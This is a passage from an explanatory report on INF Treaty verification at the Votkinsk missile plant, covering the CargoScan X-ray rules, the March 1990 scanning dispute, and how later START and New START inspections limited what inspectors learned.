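The rules on who could see the pictures gave the Soviet side the least protection. The Protocol on Inspections barred inspectors, even after they left the job, from disclosing what they had learned without the permission of the inspecting Party, which was their own government. This kept the pictures from newspapers and from other countries that Washington did not want to inform, but American missile analysts could study them freely. The Soviet side could keep information from those analysts only by keeping it out of the pictures.

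### Equipment that "can perform" other functions

The image rules applied only to CargoScan, but a more general rule in the Protocol on Inspections covered everything that inspectors carried. When inspectors landed, escorts from the host country examined their equipment to make sure that it "cannot perform functions unconnected with the inspection requirements of the Treaty" (U.S. Department of State text). The test was what a device could do, so an inspector's promise not to use a forbidden function was not enough.

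The memorandum extended the test to the equipment that the two countries installed at Votkinsk and Magna, and applied it at every stage, from first examination through installation and testing to daily operation. The inspecting Party could not install or keep using equipment that "can perform, or does perform" unconnected functions, and had to remove it from the country.

A suspicious host can more easily enforce a rule about what a device is able to do than a rule about how it is used. The host can examine the device once, seal it and check the seal, whereas enforcing a rule about use requires watching the device all the time and understanding what it is doing. The radios for the inspectors who patrolled the fence were the simplest example. The rules barred components that would let the radios operate on any frequency except the agreed one, so an inspector could not use one to listen to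 the plant's communications even if ordered to. The host country could examine the radios at any time.

CargoScan fitted the rule badly because nobody could build a machine that produced X-rays strong enough to show the edge of a stage but was physically unable to show the middle. The general-purpose computers in the data centre posed a milder form of the same problem, since their owners could program them to do almost anything. Read literally, the clause would have banned equipment that the same memorandum listed by manufacturer and model.

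The clause makes more sense if it applies to the machine as installed, with its detectors set, its markers in place and perhaps a Soviet shield in front of the missile. On that reading, CargoScan's listing in the annex was strong evidence that both governments had accepted what it could do, provided that the safeguards worked. But an operator can change a setting, so this reading turns much of a rule about what the machine can do back into a rule about how operators use it. The Soviet side could reasonably ask how hard it would be to undo each safeguard, and how it would know if someone had.

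The memorandum also left open who would decide whether installed equipment broke the rules. For equipment that inspectors carried in, the host got the benefit of the doubt. The team leader could explain why an item was appropriate, but if the escort remained unconvinced, the item stayed behind and both leaders sent their written views to their governments. The clause on installed equipment applied whenever "it is established" that a device can do something unconnected with inspection, but it did not specify who had to establish this. An inspected Party could read the clause as a right to stop a machine on its own judgement, while an inspecting Party could read it as a right that needed both sides' agreement.

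### Drawings and manuals before the work

The memorandum required the inspecting Party to supply some of the information needed to judge what its equipment could do. At least ten days before a delivery, the Party had to send an inventory that matched the contents of every container to an entry in the annex and stated where at the site each major item would go. The two sides checked the contents against this list, and the inspectors could not begin installing anything until both sides had signed a joint inventory.

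The inspectors then had to hand over the installation drawings and manuals as soon as they had them at the site, and discuss them with the Soviet side before starting the work. They had to do the same with the manuals for operating, maintaining, repairing and further testing the equipment, and with any later changes to them. Soviet staff could watch the installation, the tests and the daily operation, and because they had the manuals, they could notice any step that was not in them.

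The duty covered only documents that the inspectors used at the site. It didn't extend to the manufacturer's design drawings or, at least expressly, to the programs that turned detector readings into a picture. A manual explains how to operate a machine as its maker intended, not how someone could misuse it. The Soviet side worried that someone could make CargoScan record the middle band without their noticing, and the design documents would have been more useful for checking that.

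The two governments agreed on a fuller disclosure for Magna. If either side ended the arrangement that kept imaging machines out of the Utah site, the Soviet Union could install one. First, it had to describe how the machine's design and operation would stop it from imaging the excluded parts of a missile, and how the system would store the data and let people review them. The Magna clause tied this disclosure to the "cannot perform" test so that the American side could check the machine's limits on paper before anyone unpacked it. The CargoScan clauses contain no equally explicit list, perhaps because a Soviet delegation had already examined a full-scale model of the equipment in 1988.

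### A blurred picture at Magna

The annex described the possible Soviet machine in much less detail than CargoScan, leaving even the type of radiation source to be decided later. It limited resolution to 10 millimetres and specified two modes, one for an overall picture of the object and the other for accurate measurement.

A 10-millimetre blur would have done little harm to the inspection. The stage of interest, the longest in the Pershing II, was 3.68 metres long, so the blur was less than 0.3 percent of its length. The limit would have hidden hairline gaps, small cracks and thin layers, so it could be useful where the secret is in the fine detail.

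A picture at 10 millimetres would not have hidden a missile's main design features. CargoScan's pixels were 7.2 millimetres wide, so the picture would have been only about 1.4 times as coarse in each direction, and a channel tens of centimetres across would have been plainly visible at either resolution. The strips at Votkinsk gave much more protection, because they removed the region that contained the secret and left the inspectors a sharp view of the part they needed. At Magna, that kind of protection would have had to come from the excluded areas that the Soviet side promised to build into its machine.

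A limit on resolution is also hard to enforce once a machine is running. A manufacturer can build the limit in by making the detectors wide, and then nobody can recover the lost detail. But if the machine measures finely and averages the result afterwards, a sharper image briefly exists inside the computer. The annex set the limit without requiring either method.

### Comparing neutrons with a benchmark

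Inspectors who visited missile bases used a different instrument to tell the same two missiles apart. It detected neutrons, particles that warheads give off and that pass through a canister wall. According to *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, part of the official American history, an SS-25 with its single warhead produced a different pattern of fast neutrons from an SS-20 with three. The method could not have worked at the Votkinsk gate, because missiles left there without warheads.

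The negotiators had the two sides measure genuine missiles once and compare every later reading with the result, so that no one had to ask what a reading meant in physical terms. In the summer of 1989, before the memorandum was signed, a special American team went to two Soviet bases, one with SS-20s and the other with SS-25s. The written procedure called for the inspectors to choose two missiles of each type from nine that the Soviet side presented. The Soviet side took the readings while the inspectors watched, then opened one canister of each type, chosen by the inspectors, to confirm that the right missile was inside.

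For the benchmark, Soviet staff took at least two readings at each of 73 to 97 points per missile. There were 57 points on a horizontal grid beneath the front of the canister, 9 along its top and 7 up one side, and staff could add up to 24 more on the grid. The result for each point was the average for the two missiles of that type.

A later inspection used far fewer measurement points, with at most ten on the grid and four along the top. If every reading came within 50 percent of the SS-25 benchmark for the same point, both sides accepted that the missile was lawful. Otherwise, the Soviet side had to open the canister. The inspectors could also choose one canister at each site to be opened regardless of the readings. This went beyond the 1987 protocol, which allowed only outside checks at the bases.

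The wide tolerance served both sides. Two readings at the same point could differ by 30 percent before the rules called for a third reading, so a much tighter margin would have produced false alarms. The wide tolerance also meant inspectors had no reason to measure a warhead precisely. If neutron output rose in proportion to the number of warheads, three warheads would read about 200 percent above one, far outside the margin. The actual readings also depended on where the warheads sat, so the sides compared patterns at many points.

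The benchmark revealed something about Soviet warheads, and the inspectors read actual numbers at each later visit. But the sides made the detailed survey only once, on a few missiles, and agreed in advance on what each later reading would determine. CargoScan had no comparable pass mark, so an inspector had to judge each image by eye.

The Soviet side could also study the neutron detectors more thoroughly than it could study CargoScan. The United States had to bring in three complete sets, and the Soviet side chose one to buy, which it could take apart completely. It could only partly dismantle the other two, without damaging them, because the Americans needed them to work. The Soviet side had thirty days to decide whether to allow that type of detector.

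Letting the Soviet side choose made it risky to hide an extra function in the equipment. If the Americans had altered one of the three sets, the Soviet side would have missed it two times in three. With two altered sets, the chance of missing both fell to one in three, and with all three altered it was zero. These odds assume that the Soviet engineers would recognise an alteration when they saw one. The method works for portable equipment that a country can afford to buy and ruin, but nobody was going to supply three CargoScans.

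### Limits on measuring, keeping and seeing

Each rule in the memorandum limited what an instrument measured about the missile, what the inspectors kept, or who could see the information.

| What the rule limited | Rules in the memorandum and protocol | How the inspected Party could check |
|---|---|---|
| What the instrument measured | Two strips, markers, detector height, shield, notice and power checks, 10 mm at Magna, up to 14 neutron readings | Its own detectors, instruments and stopwatch, and examination of the equipment |
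| What the inspectors kept | Erasure after an overrun, permanent storage at the portal | Watching the operator, reading the monthly report |
| Who saw it | Two signed paper copies, inspectors' duty not to disclose | Almost no means of checking within the other government |

Limits on what the equipment could measure were the most dependable. A country that blocks radiation with its own shield does not have to trust anyone afterwards, and it can keep using the shield if relations get worse. Limits on what data is kept depend on a deletion that an observer cannot fully verify, and limits on who sees an image depend on the good faith of the government that has it. The neutron rules relied mainly on limiting measurement, and they let the inspectors keep the few numbers they took.

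Limiting the measurement also made it harder for the inspecting Party to detect an unexpected trick. A builder trying to disguise an SS-20 might have fitted a sleeve to its second stage to make the casing look 20 centimetres longer at the edges. A full X-ray would probably have exposed the sleeve, because the fuel inside would end in the wrong place, but the two permitted strips might not have shown it. The Americans' protection against that kind of disguise was their right to open eight canisters a year.

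## What was the dispute of March 1990 about, and how was it settled?

The Memorandum of Agreement specified CargoScan's beam and the part of the missile it could show, but not who would declare the machine ready. In February 1990 the Americans declared it ready and announced that every missile leaving Votkinsk must now go through it. The Soviet side disagreed. One missile then waited at the gate for eight days, three left without a scan, and the American Secretary of State protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both governments settled the dispute at the plant before the end of March.

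The fullest account is the official American history, in the Federation of American Scientists edition. Lifflander, one of the inspectors at the gate, told his version 25 years later in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (The Moscow Times, 2015).

### Eight days in the inspection building

Soviet officials raised their objections in late February, before any missile was involved. According to the official history, they objected to the storage of images on magnetic tape, the joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson of the US Army, who had returned that month for a second spell as site commander, answered each objection. He argued that the treaty and the memorandum, then about two months old, already authorised the machine and the procedures for using it. The Soviet officials did not accept this.

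On Thursday 1 March the Soviet side declared that a railcar carrying a missile was about to leave. Peterson's inspectors carried out the usual visual check and hand measurements. Lifflander was inside the railcar measuring the canister when the lights briefly failed. Once the inspectors had confirmed that the car held a missile, Peterson asked for a scan. The Soviet side refused to move the car into the scanning area because it had not yet agreed that CargoScan was operational.

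The two sides avoided a confrontation that day by agreeing to park the railcar in the climate-controlled inspection building inside the American compound, where the inspectors could watch it constantly while officials in Moscow and Washington looked for a solution. Lifflander recalls that the White House had asked the Kremlin for a time-out. Americans and Soviets watched the car together, and the Soviet guards put their weapons on the floor while the inspectors threw a football around.

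The delay hurt the Soviets more than the Americans. The inspectors were at the gate round the clock anyway, but the plant had a missile to deliver, and the Defence Ministry had warned that it would be fined for late delivery. The Soviets told the Americans that the fines had reached $27,000 and asked, only half joking, whether they would help to pay.

On the evening of Friday 9 March, plant officials announced that they were taking the railcar out at once and that further missiles would leave without scans. Peterson declared that the Soviet side had denied the United States its treaty right to image the missile. He called for photographs and asked for the canister to be opened, which the treaty allowed up to eight times a year. The Soviet side opened it, and the inspectors saw the three stages of an SS-25 by flashlight. The railcar then left, and two more missile cars followed later the same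 day, after hand measurements and over American objections.

The inspectors lost little information. They had looked inside one of the three canisters, and the other two left the plant after the same outside checks that every unopened missile had gone through since July 1988. Neither account mentions a request to open those two. The Americans may have been saving their permitted openings for later in the treaty year, or they may have had none left.

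### Why the protest came from the Secretary of State

The following week, Secretary of State James Baker sent a letter of protest to Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze. The Los Angeles Times reported the letter on 15 March, describing the dispute as narrow and technical and the protest as probably the highest-level complaint yet made about the INF Treaty.

The timing explains much of this. A week earlier, news had come out that East Germany possessed 24 Soviet-made SS-23s, a shorter-range missile that the treaty banned. Moscow replied that it had handed them over before the treaty took effect. The administration expected to sign agreements on strategic nuclear weapons and on conventional forces that year, and it worried that conservative critics would use the two episodes to attack both agreements. Lifflander names Senator Jesse Helms among the critics who were already citing CargoScan's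 delays as evidence that nobody could verify such treaties. The delays were public knowledge, as the Los Angeles Times (1989) had reported in June 1989 that the inspectors would have the scanner "soon".

The United States had also refused to conclude further strategic agreements until the Soviet Union corrected a breach of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a radar at Krasnoyarsk. *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford, 2020), a State Department review of 35 years of American compliance reports, describes this refusal. Shevardnadze eventually admitted that the radar was a clear violation and promised to eliminate it. Having taken a firm position on the radar, the administration could not easily ignore an open refusal at Votkinsk.

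### Where the accounts conflict

The Los Angeles Times reported that all three canisters left on Saturday, 10 March. The official history and Lifflander both date the first departure to Friday, 9 March, and the history puts the other two later the same day. The time difference cannot explain this, because Votkinsk was several hours ahead of Washington, so Friday evening there was still Friday in Washington. The last two railcars may have left after midnight. More likely, the newspaper's sources had simplified the story, since they also said the Soviets had held one canister back for at least a day, when the railcar had waited eight days.

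The same article describes the memorandum as more than a year old, but it was twelve weeks old. The reporter may have been thinking of the December 1988 agreed statement on Votkinsk procedures, which was more than a year old. The mistake makes the Soviet objections look much later than they were, as if the government had been stalling. Soviet officials objected about two months after the memorandum was signed, and only weeks after technicians had installed the X-ray source. The rules in dispute were also new, since the December 1989 memorandum had "clarified, altered, and authorized" the equipment and procedures at both gates, according to another passage of the history in the Federation of American Scientists edition.

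The columnists Evans and Novak wrote in The Washington Post that Soviet guards had drawn pistols on unarmed American technicians, but this is very probably false. Lifflander calls the claim hysterical. He writes that two soldiers with Kalashnikovs accompanied every missile car and never pointed their rifles at anyone. The official history calls the departure of the missiles extremely serious, so it is very unlikely to have left out such an incident, and it mentions none.

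It is less clear who made the American decisions. Lifflander writes that Washington had formally given the team at Votkinsk full authority, but he also describes the White House negotiating with the Kremlin. According to the official history, senior officials in both countries reviewed the problem. Perhaps the team could decide what to ask for at the gate, such as the opening of the canister, while the two governments dealt with the refusal.

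### What the Soviet side feared

All three accounts of Soviet motives are American. The official history is the inspection agency's own, the newspaper relied on sources in Washington, and Lifflander was an American inspector. The Soviet press seems to have paid the dispute little attention. The Foreign Broadcast Information Service, which translated foreign media for the American government, published arms control digests on 3 and 18 April 1990, and neither lists a Soviet article about Votkinsk. The 18 April digest does list a March article with a headline about a military deputy questioning the wisdom of the INF Treaty, so the treaty had critics in both Moscow and Washington.

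The accounts give different lists of fears.

| Soviet concern | Who reports it | How well other evidence supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The image might show more than the missile's dimensions | Los Angeles Times, Lifflander | Strongly: the memorandum confines the image to two strips |
| Storage on magnetic tape | Official history | Fairly well: the memorandum leaves control of the tapes open |
| Joint operating procedures | Official history | Strongly: American officials later said they had changed their procedures |
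| X-ray safety, including the solid fuel | Official history, Lifflander | Well as a concern, weakly as a danger |
| The machine did not match the memorandum | Los Angeles Times | One source, with no details |

The official history's list does not include the fear that an image would show too much, but this fear probably lay behind the objection about tape, since a permanent record is a problem only if it contains something secret. The use of tape cannot have been a surprise, because the memorandum listed the tape drives. But the memorandum did not put the stored images under joint control, as it did the radiation detectors for the railcars. The rule on overruns required erasure only "from the memory" of the equipment, so a Soviet official could reasonably ask whether that included a tape.

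The official history's phrase "X-ray safety procedures" may refer to the safety of people working near the beam as much as to that of the missile. Only Lifflander mentions the fuel. The dose from a scan was so small that harm to the fuel was unlikely, but the Soviet side was entitled to ask about it. The memorandum required the Soviet Union to describe its safety controls, warning systems and shielding in full before it could install an imaging machine at Magna. The CargoScan clauses placed no equivalent duty on the United States, so the Soviet officials at Votkinsk may have been asking for what the Americans had secured for themselves in Utah.

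The complaint that the machine did not conform precisely to the memorandum is the hardest to assess, because the Los Angeles Times reported it without describing the mismatch. A determined critic could have found one in the memorandum itself, where the pixel width listed in the annex disagrees with the annex's figures for railcar speed and pulse rate. No source connects this discrepancy with the Soviet complaint, but it shows how easily a machine could fail to match such a detailed description.

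Soviet officials had objected before any delivery was late, so the plant's fines explain the missile's departure on 9 March better than they explain the objections.

The objections may also have been partly a pretext. The Soviet side had reason to prefer the annual openings to a scanner, and arguing about procedures was a respectable way to delay it. The Soviet side's acceptance of the scanner after five days of technical talks is evidence against this, but it isn't conclusive, because Baker's protest had by then made further delay more damaging.

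### Did the Americans need Soviet agreement?

The official history records that Peterson cited the treaty and the memorandum but does not give the arguments. The account below is therefore an interpretation of the memorandum, based on the Federation of American Scientists text, and not a record of what either side claimed.

The American case begins with the delivery rules, under which the inspecting Party was "permitted to begin installing and using the equipment" once both sides had checked a shipment against the annex and signed a joint inventory. The X-ray source was in place by January, so the Soviet side had presumably signed for it. On this reading, the Americans needed no further consent.

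Other clauses strengthen this case by showing that the negotiators wrote in a requirement for consent when they wanted one. The Soviet Union had to approve the American neutron detectors before inspectors could use them at missile bases. Neither side could install devices for authenticating data until both had agreed how the devices would work. The Soviet Union could not begin installing an imaging machine at Magna until the two sides had agreed how to use it. The CargoScan clauses have no such condition. They already set out the methods of use, and they state that the machine "shall be used" to image canisters declared to hold a large missile.

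The Soviet case rests on the steps that the memorandum placed between installing CargoScan and scanning a missile with it.

1. The inspectors had to provide the operating manuals and discuss them with the Soviet side before using them.
2. The two sides had to set objective criteria, "jointly" and "upon installation", for judging whether the machine was working properly when a picture came out poor.
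3. Within three months of installation, they had to finish testing the two candidate types of radiation detector for the railcar.
4. Before each scan, the Soviet side had to put its markers and the radiation detectors on the railcar and confirm the height of the X-ray detectors.

The first of these is weaker than it looks, because the inspectors had to discuss the manuals but did not have to win agreement. If agreement had been required, the Soviet side could have kept the machine idle indefinitely by continuing to object. Still, discussing something means taking the other side's points seriously, and Soviet officials could argue that being referred back to the treaty did not count as discussion.

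The duty to set criteria supports the Soviet case less than it first appears to. The criteria were for deciding whether a poor picture was the machine's fault, so their absence would not have prevented a first scan. It would have mattered if the scan had produced a bad picture, because the two sides would have had no agreed way to tell a faulty machine from a badly placed missile. Both sides also shared the duty, so if the criteria did not exist by March, neither government could put all the blame on the other.

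The best argument in the text for the Soviet position concerns the detector tests. On 1 March the two sides were still within the three months allowed for the tests, yet every scan needed these detectors on the railcar. Together, these provisions suggest that scanning should wait until the tests were over, or at least until both sides had some detectors to use. The Americans could reply that the memorandum let the two sides use both kinds of detector if they could not choose one, and that nothing in it postponed scanning until the tests ended. The text supports either reading. The accounts do not record how far the tests had got.

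The Soviet side could also prevent scans in practice, because the Americans could not scan a missile on their own. Soviet staff were needed for the steps before each scan and had to move the railcar into position. The memorandum required this work, so refusing to do it was no more lawful than blocking the track.

The text favours the Americans on whether they needed Soviet permission, but it does not settle whether both sides had completed the preparations. How to judge the Soviet actions on 9 March depends on that second question. If CargoScan was not yet ready, the old procedure still applied, and the Soviet side followed it by allowing measurements and opening a canister. If it was ready, the departures denied the United States an inspection it was entitled to. Either way, the Soviet side unilaterally ended the agreed holding arrangement before the two governments' experts had met.

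### The four-hour rule

One clause in the memorandum nearly covered the case of a missile held up at the gate by an X-ray machine. Before each scan, the inspectors had to calibrate CargoScan in front of Soviet staff. If they found a fault and could not repair it within four hours, the railcar could leave unscanned. But if the Soviet side or an outside event beyond anyone's control had caused the fault, the railcar had to stay until the machine worked again. A similar limit applied if a scan produced an image too poor to show whether the missile was an SS-20.

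| Situation | What the memorandum required | What happened to the railcar |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors find a fault before the scan | Repair within four hours | It left unscanned if the repair took longer |
| The inspected Party or an outside event causes the fault | Repair | It stayed until the machine worked |
| The picture is too poor and the machine is faulty | Repair within four hours | It left without a repeat scan if the repair took longer |
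| The picture is too poor but the machine works | Repeat the scan | It went through again |
| The picture shows more than the permitted zone | Erase it and repeat the scan | It went through again |
| The two sides disagree about whether the machine is ready | Nothing | Nothing |

The rule sensibly made the Americans bear the risk that their own machine would be unreliable and the Soviet side bear the risk of its own interference. But the inspectors did the calibrating, so the four hours began only when they accepted that something was wrong. In March 1990 they maintained that nothing was wrong, so the four hours never began.

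Each side could still have argued from the rule by analogy. The Soviet side could point out that under the rule a broken machine could delay a missile for at most four hours, whereas a disputed one had delayed this missile for eight days. The Americans could answer that the railcar had to stay when the inspected Party caused the problem, and that only the Soviet refusal was preventing the scan. Each argument depends on that side being right about whether CargoScan was ready.

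Extending the rule to cover disputes over readiness would not have been enough to close the gap. If such a dispute had counted as a breakdown, the Soviet side could have escaped any scan by objecting and waiting four hours. If it had counted as interference by the inspected Party, the Americans could have declared an unfinished machine ready and held missiles until the Soviet side gave in. The memorandum needed a method for deciding whether the machine was ready, and that method had to be in place before the first missile arrived.

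### Five days of talks

After the missiles left, the two governments agreed to send experts to the plant. George Look, who represented the Secretary of Defense on the Special Verification Commission, led the American delegation, and Lev Kokurin, the Soviet defence industry's representative for Votkinsk, led the Soviet one. The other participants included Peterson, Colonel George Connell, who directed portal monitoring at the American inspection agency, and Anatoly Tomilov of the Soviet Ministry of Defence Industries. According to Lifflander, the experts arrived in the week after the missiles left. They worked on the procedures and technical questions for five days.

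The official history names two Soviet officials, both from the defence industry, which designed and built the missiles. The industry's officials had the most to lose from a revealing image or a late delivery, and they were the people who would know what a given image could show. Their presence fits a dispute about design secrets and production schedules better than one about treaty law.

The agreed changes are still largely unknown. The official history describes them as technical and operational steps that addressed the Soviet concerns without altering CargoScan's ability to work within the limits of the memorandum. In return, the Soviets agreed to let the machine begin operating. By the end of March the inspectors were scanning missiles "in accordance with the new procedures".

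These phrases suggest that the Americans changed something, although Peterson had argued that the memorandum already authorised their procedures. The changes cannot have been drastic, since the experts agreed on them in five days and the machine kept its full permitted function. New arrangements for keeping tapes, more Soviet participation in operating the machine, or better safety instructions would all fit the description, but a rebuilt detector array would not. The source does not record which of the three Soviet concerns led to which change, and the agreement may have included points left off the official list.

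Under the memorandum, the two sides could reach a preliminary agreement on different or additional procedures that achieved the same results, and use them until the Special Verification Commission agreed. The experts could therefore restart scanning without waiting for a formal amendment. The history stresses that the changes left CargoScan's abilities intact, which resembles this "same results" test, although it does not mention the clause.

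The five days also suggest that the crisis was avoidable. Soviet officials had listed their concerns in late February, and there was evidently a settlement both sides could accept. The experts who found it arrived only after three missiles had left and two foreign ministers had become involved. In February they would have faced the same questions under much less pressure, with no railcar waiting and no fines mounting.

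### Violation or ambiguity?

Lifflander writes that the Americans declared the incident a treaty "ambiguity" rather than a violation. In arms control, an ambiguity is an open question about compliance, while a violation is a finding that the other side broke its obligations. The milder term left room for a settlement while the two governments were negotiating larger treaties, and it fairly described a dispute over unclear rules.

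The American government later classed the refusal to allow CargoScan scans as a violation, the stronger category. It did so in a March 1993 report to Congress on treaty compliance, which the Senate had demanded when it approved the START treaty on strategic weapons. Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, quotes the passages on the INF Treaty, where the refusal is the last of six items under violations. According to the report, the refusal lasted ten days in March 1990, which would fit a count from the 1st to the weekend of the departures. The report adds that the Soviets had objected to American procedures, "which were then modified for Soviet acceptance".

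The two labels are less contradictory than they seem. Lifflander describes what the Americans declared at the time, while the 1993 report was written in response to a request from Congress for a list of violations and probable violations, with their resolutions. The list had no category for disagreements over unclear rules and did not rank items by seriousness. Nobody doubted that the Soviet side had refused the scans, whereas the SS-23s in Eastern Europe, which were actual banned missiles, appear separately as only a "probable" violation because the facts and the law were in doubt.

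It is unclear how the 1991 annual compliance report, the first after the dispute, classified it. President Bush's covering letter of 15 February 1991 mentions "several new compliance issues" (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1991). These could include CargoScan, but the report also examined the SS-23s.

These are all American judgements. The Special Verification Commission consisted only of the two parties, so no neutral body could rule on whether the machine had been ready on 1 March. The 1993 report's heading is hard to reconcile with its statement that the United States changed its procedures, since the Americans would have had little reason to accommodate the Soviet objections if they had been baseless. But the change does not prove that the objections were legally sound, since a government may adjust a procedure simply to get its inspections going.

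Hafemeister, a physicist who worked on arms control treaties for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, judged that none of the six violations was militarily significant and put them down mostly to Soviet sloppiness and some disagreement about procedures. He favoured arms control and wrote partly to criticise the report, which gave far more space to violations than to the missiles the Soviet Union had destroyed. But the facts of the CargoScan case support him. At most two missiles left Votkinsk that week without anyone looking inside their canisters, and from the end of March the Americans could scan later ones. Ford, who was highly critical of Moscow's record, writes that the early problems in carrying out the INF Treaty "were all ultimately resolved".

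## How did later nuclear inspections limit what inspectors learned?

Scanning continued at Votkinsk under the March 1990 procedures. The official history, in the Federation of American Scientists edition, describes the dispute as the one major exception to a routine that otherwise developed as the negotiators had planned. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which ran the American post, states in its 2007 fact sheet *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)* that the right to scan ended with INF portal monitoring on 31 May 2001, 13 years after the treaty came into force. The Americans could therefore scan missiles for a little over eleven years. The fact sheet does not give the date of the last scan, so scanning may have stopped earlier.

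The inspectors stayed after 2001 because of a second treaty, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which was signed in July 1991 and limited long-range nuclear weapons, including the SS-25. American monitoring under START began at Votkinsk in January 1995 and lasted until the treaty expired in December 2009. Both treaties' rules applied at the same gate for more than six years, and a list kept by the U.S. Department of Defense includes an agreement on applying them concurrently.

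### What START asked at the gate

The U.S. State Department's *Procedures for Continuous Monitoring*, an annex to START, allows X-ray imaging only for a container or canister that the host declares to hold no missile, and only if the host prefers imaging to opening it. DTRA's fact sheet leaves out this exception and summarizes the change as START not allowing X-ray imaging.

| Cargo at the gate | INF rules | START rules |
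|---|---|---|
| Canister declared to hold a missile | Outside measurement, a scan of two strips, up to eight openings a year | Outside measurement at points the host chose, and a reading of the missile's serial number |
| Canister declared to hold no missile | The host had to show that it held no SS-20 | The host opened an end, took the contents out or had them imaged |

Under START, monitors did the intrusive checking where the host had the least to hide. If a canister held no missile, even a close inspection could not reveal a missile's design. Once the monitors had measured a canister declared to hold a missile, the annex exempted it from further inspection.

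This worked because START required different information. The INF inspectors had to know which of two similar missiles was in the tube, since one was illegal. START allowed the SS-25 and limited the numbers, so the monitors needed to count the missiles leaving the plant and be able to recognise each one later. Any canister the host declared to be a missile counted as one. A host that falsely declared an empty canister full would only have used up its own allowance. Russia had to put a unique identifier, in effect a serial number, on every mobile missile, and inspectors who later found that missile at a base could check the number against the shared list.

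The outside check left a gap because a canister of the right size could have held a different missile from the one declared. The monitors could no longer look inside, and after May 2001 they could not rely on INF openings either. START relied on inspections elsewhere to make such a swap risky.

The monitors used simple equipment. The U.S. State Department's *Characteristics and Methods of Use of Equipment for the Perimeter and Portal* lists infrared beams, road sensors, video cameras and scales that the host supplied. It lists no X-ray machine, though the parties could agree on other equipment. The department's *Equipment for Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* lists tape measures, flashlights and an instant camera for checking missiles.

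Two of the equipment rules dealt with excess information. The parties had to agree on each camera's fixed field of view, which determined in advance what it could record. The monitors also had to send their data home unencrypted, so Russian officials could read it. The Americans could attach devices to confirm that a camera's signal was genuine and unaltered. This arrangement is possible only when the data contain nothing that the host wants to keep from the inspector.

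The change in what START's negotiators needed to know is enough to explain why they dropped the scanner. According to the official history, they had watched the INF portals closely, but none of this shows that the CargoScan dispute caused their decision.

### Why New START has no permanent gate

Portal monitoring ended with START. American inspectors left Votkinsk on 4 December 2009, the day before the treaty expired. RIA Novosti's *Russia opposes monitoring of missile plants under new deal with U.S* (2009) quoted a source insisting that the next treaty should not cover missile factories.

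The two governments had signed an agreement on the Americans' departure in October. Scoop's *Start Follow-On Negotiations, Geneva* (2009) reproduces an American diplomatic cable that contains it. The Americans had to remove their equipment or hand it over, and return the buildings the Soviet side had put up for them. Russian experts could examine everything that was going home while the Americans packed it, so Russia kept control until the end over what the inspectors took away.

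American politicians argued about who had given up monitoring at the gate. The Washington Times (2009) reported Republican warnings that the closure would cripple Washington's ability to police Russian reductions. Obama administration officials replied that they had been "stuck" with a deal made under President Bush. Paula DeSutter, who was responsible for verification under Bush, told The Washington Times (2009) that she had sent Moscow a proposal in November 2008, but that it was not a negotiated agreement and the new team could have changed it. *Revisiting Votkinsk* (2009), a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk, read the story as confirming that the Bush administration had made the concession. DeSutter and the Obama officials could both be right, since it is hard to restore a demand after proposing to drop it.

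Russia's case rested at least partly on reciprocity, although the sources describe its refusal in more detail than its reasons. The United States had no mobile missiles, but it had designated its Peacekeeper missile as mobile to win Soviet consent to monitoring under START, which opened an American plant to inspection, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011). Peacekeeper production then stopped, and Russia's right to monitor the plant at Promontory, Utah, ended on 27 April 2001. The post at Magna closed five weeks later. Americans continued to monitor a Russian factory for the next eight and a half years, with no Russian monitors at an American one.

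Russia made a similar argument about telemetry, the measurements a missile broadcasts during a test flight. START required both sides to broadcast nearly all of it unencrypted and to exchange tapes. Russia objected that it revealed more than the United States did, because it was testing new missiles while the United States occasionally tested old ones. New START, signed in April 2010, cut the exchange to at most five launches a year for each side.

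The case against keeping the gate was that the United States had less need for the information. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Soviet Union had built dozens of missiles a year in the 1980s, while Russia was adding six or seven. At that rate, a team of up to 30 people would have waited an average of about eight weeks for each missile. Fifteen years of START had also given Washington a good count of the existing force. New START instead required at least 48 hours' notice before a missile left a factory, and extended the serial numbers to every missile and heavy bomber it covered. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* added that inspectors had about 35 Russian sites to cover instead of about 70, so they could visit a larger share each year.

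Critics replied that this removed the only independent count of new missiles. Russia would supply both the notice and the serial numbers, so an undeclared missile would have neither. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* carried the subtitle "Potemkin Village Verification". Ellen Tauscher, the State Department official responsible for arms control, conceded that the United States would not have the same oversight of Votkinsk, but thought the other measures would provide what it needed. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee agreed with her in *Senate Executive Report 111-6*, where it found it hard to believe that Russia could build enough spare missiles and launchers for a militarily significant secret force.

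The critics were right that a few undeclared missiles would have been harder to notice without the gate. But the defenders had the better argument about how much this mattered, because a few extra missiles would have changed little between two countries that each had hundreds.

Part of the quarrel was about intelligence rather than compliance. The Congressional Research Service distinguishes what a country needs to know to verify a treaty from what it would like to know about a rival's weapons. Telemetry moved from the first group to the second when New START dropped the limit on the weight a missile could carry, and Defense Secretary Robert Gates said the United States did not need it to check compliance. In this report's terms, telemetry had become excess information, and the two sides chose to exchange small amounts of it to reassure each other.

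Inspections under New START ended despite the limits on what inspectors could learn. The United States announced on 31 January 2023 that Russia was refusing them, and Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty three weeks later, according to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. In January 2026, Donald Trump said, "If it expires, it expires," in an interview quoted by The Moscow Times (2026). The treaty expired the next month with no replacement.

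### Counting warheads without seeing them

START and New START also used covers to limit what inspectors learned about warheads. A long-range missile can carry several reentry vehicles, the cones that protect warheads during their return through the atmosphere. START assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, and inspectors could visit up to ten missiles a year to make sure none carried more.

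FAS's *Procedures for the Inspection of Covered Objects, Containers, Launch Canisters, Vehicles* describes how the host could limit what inspectors saw. The host could prepare the front of the missile out of the inspectors' sight while they watched or sealed the exits to prevent anyone from removing a warhead. The host could then cover the reentry vehicles, after the inspectors had looked at the covers and measured the hard ones. The inspectors had 15 minutes to count the reentry vehicles from a place that the host chose, no more than five metres away.

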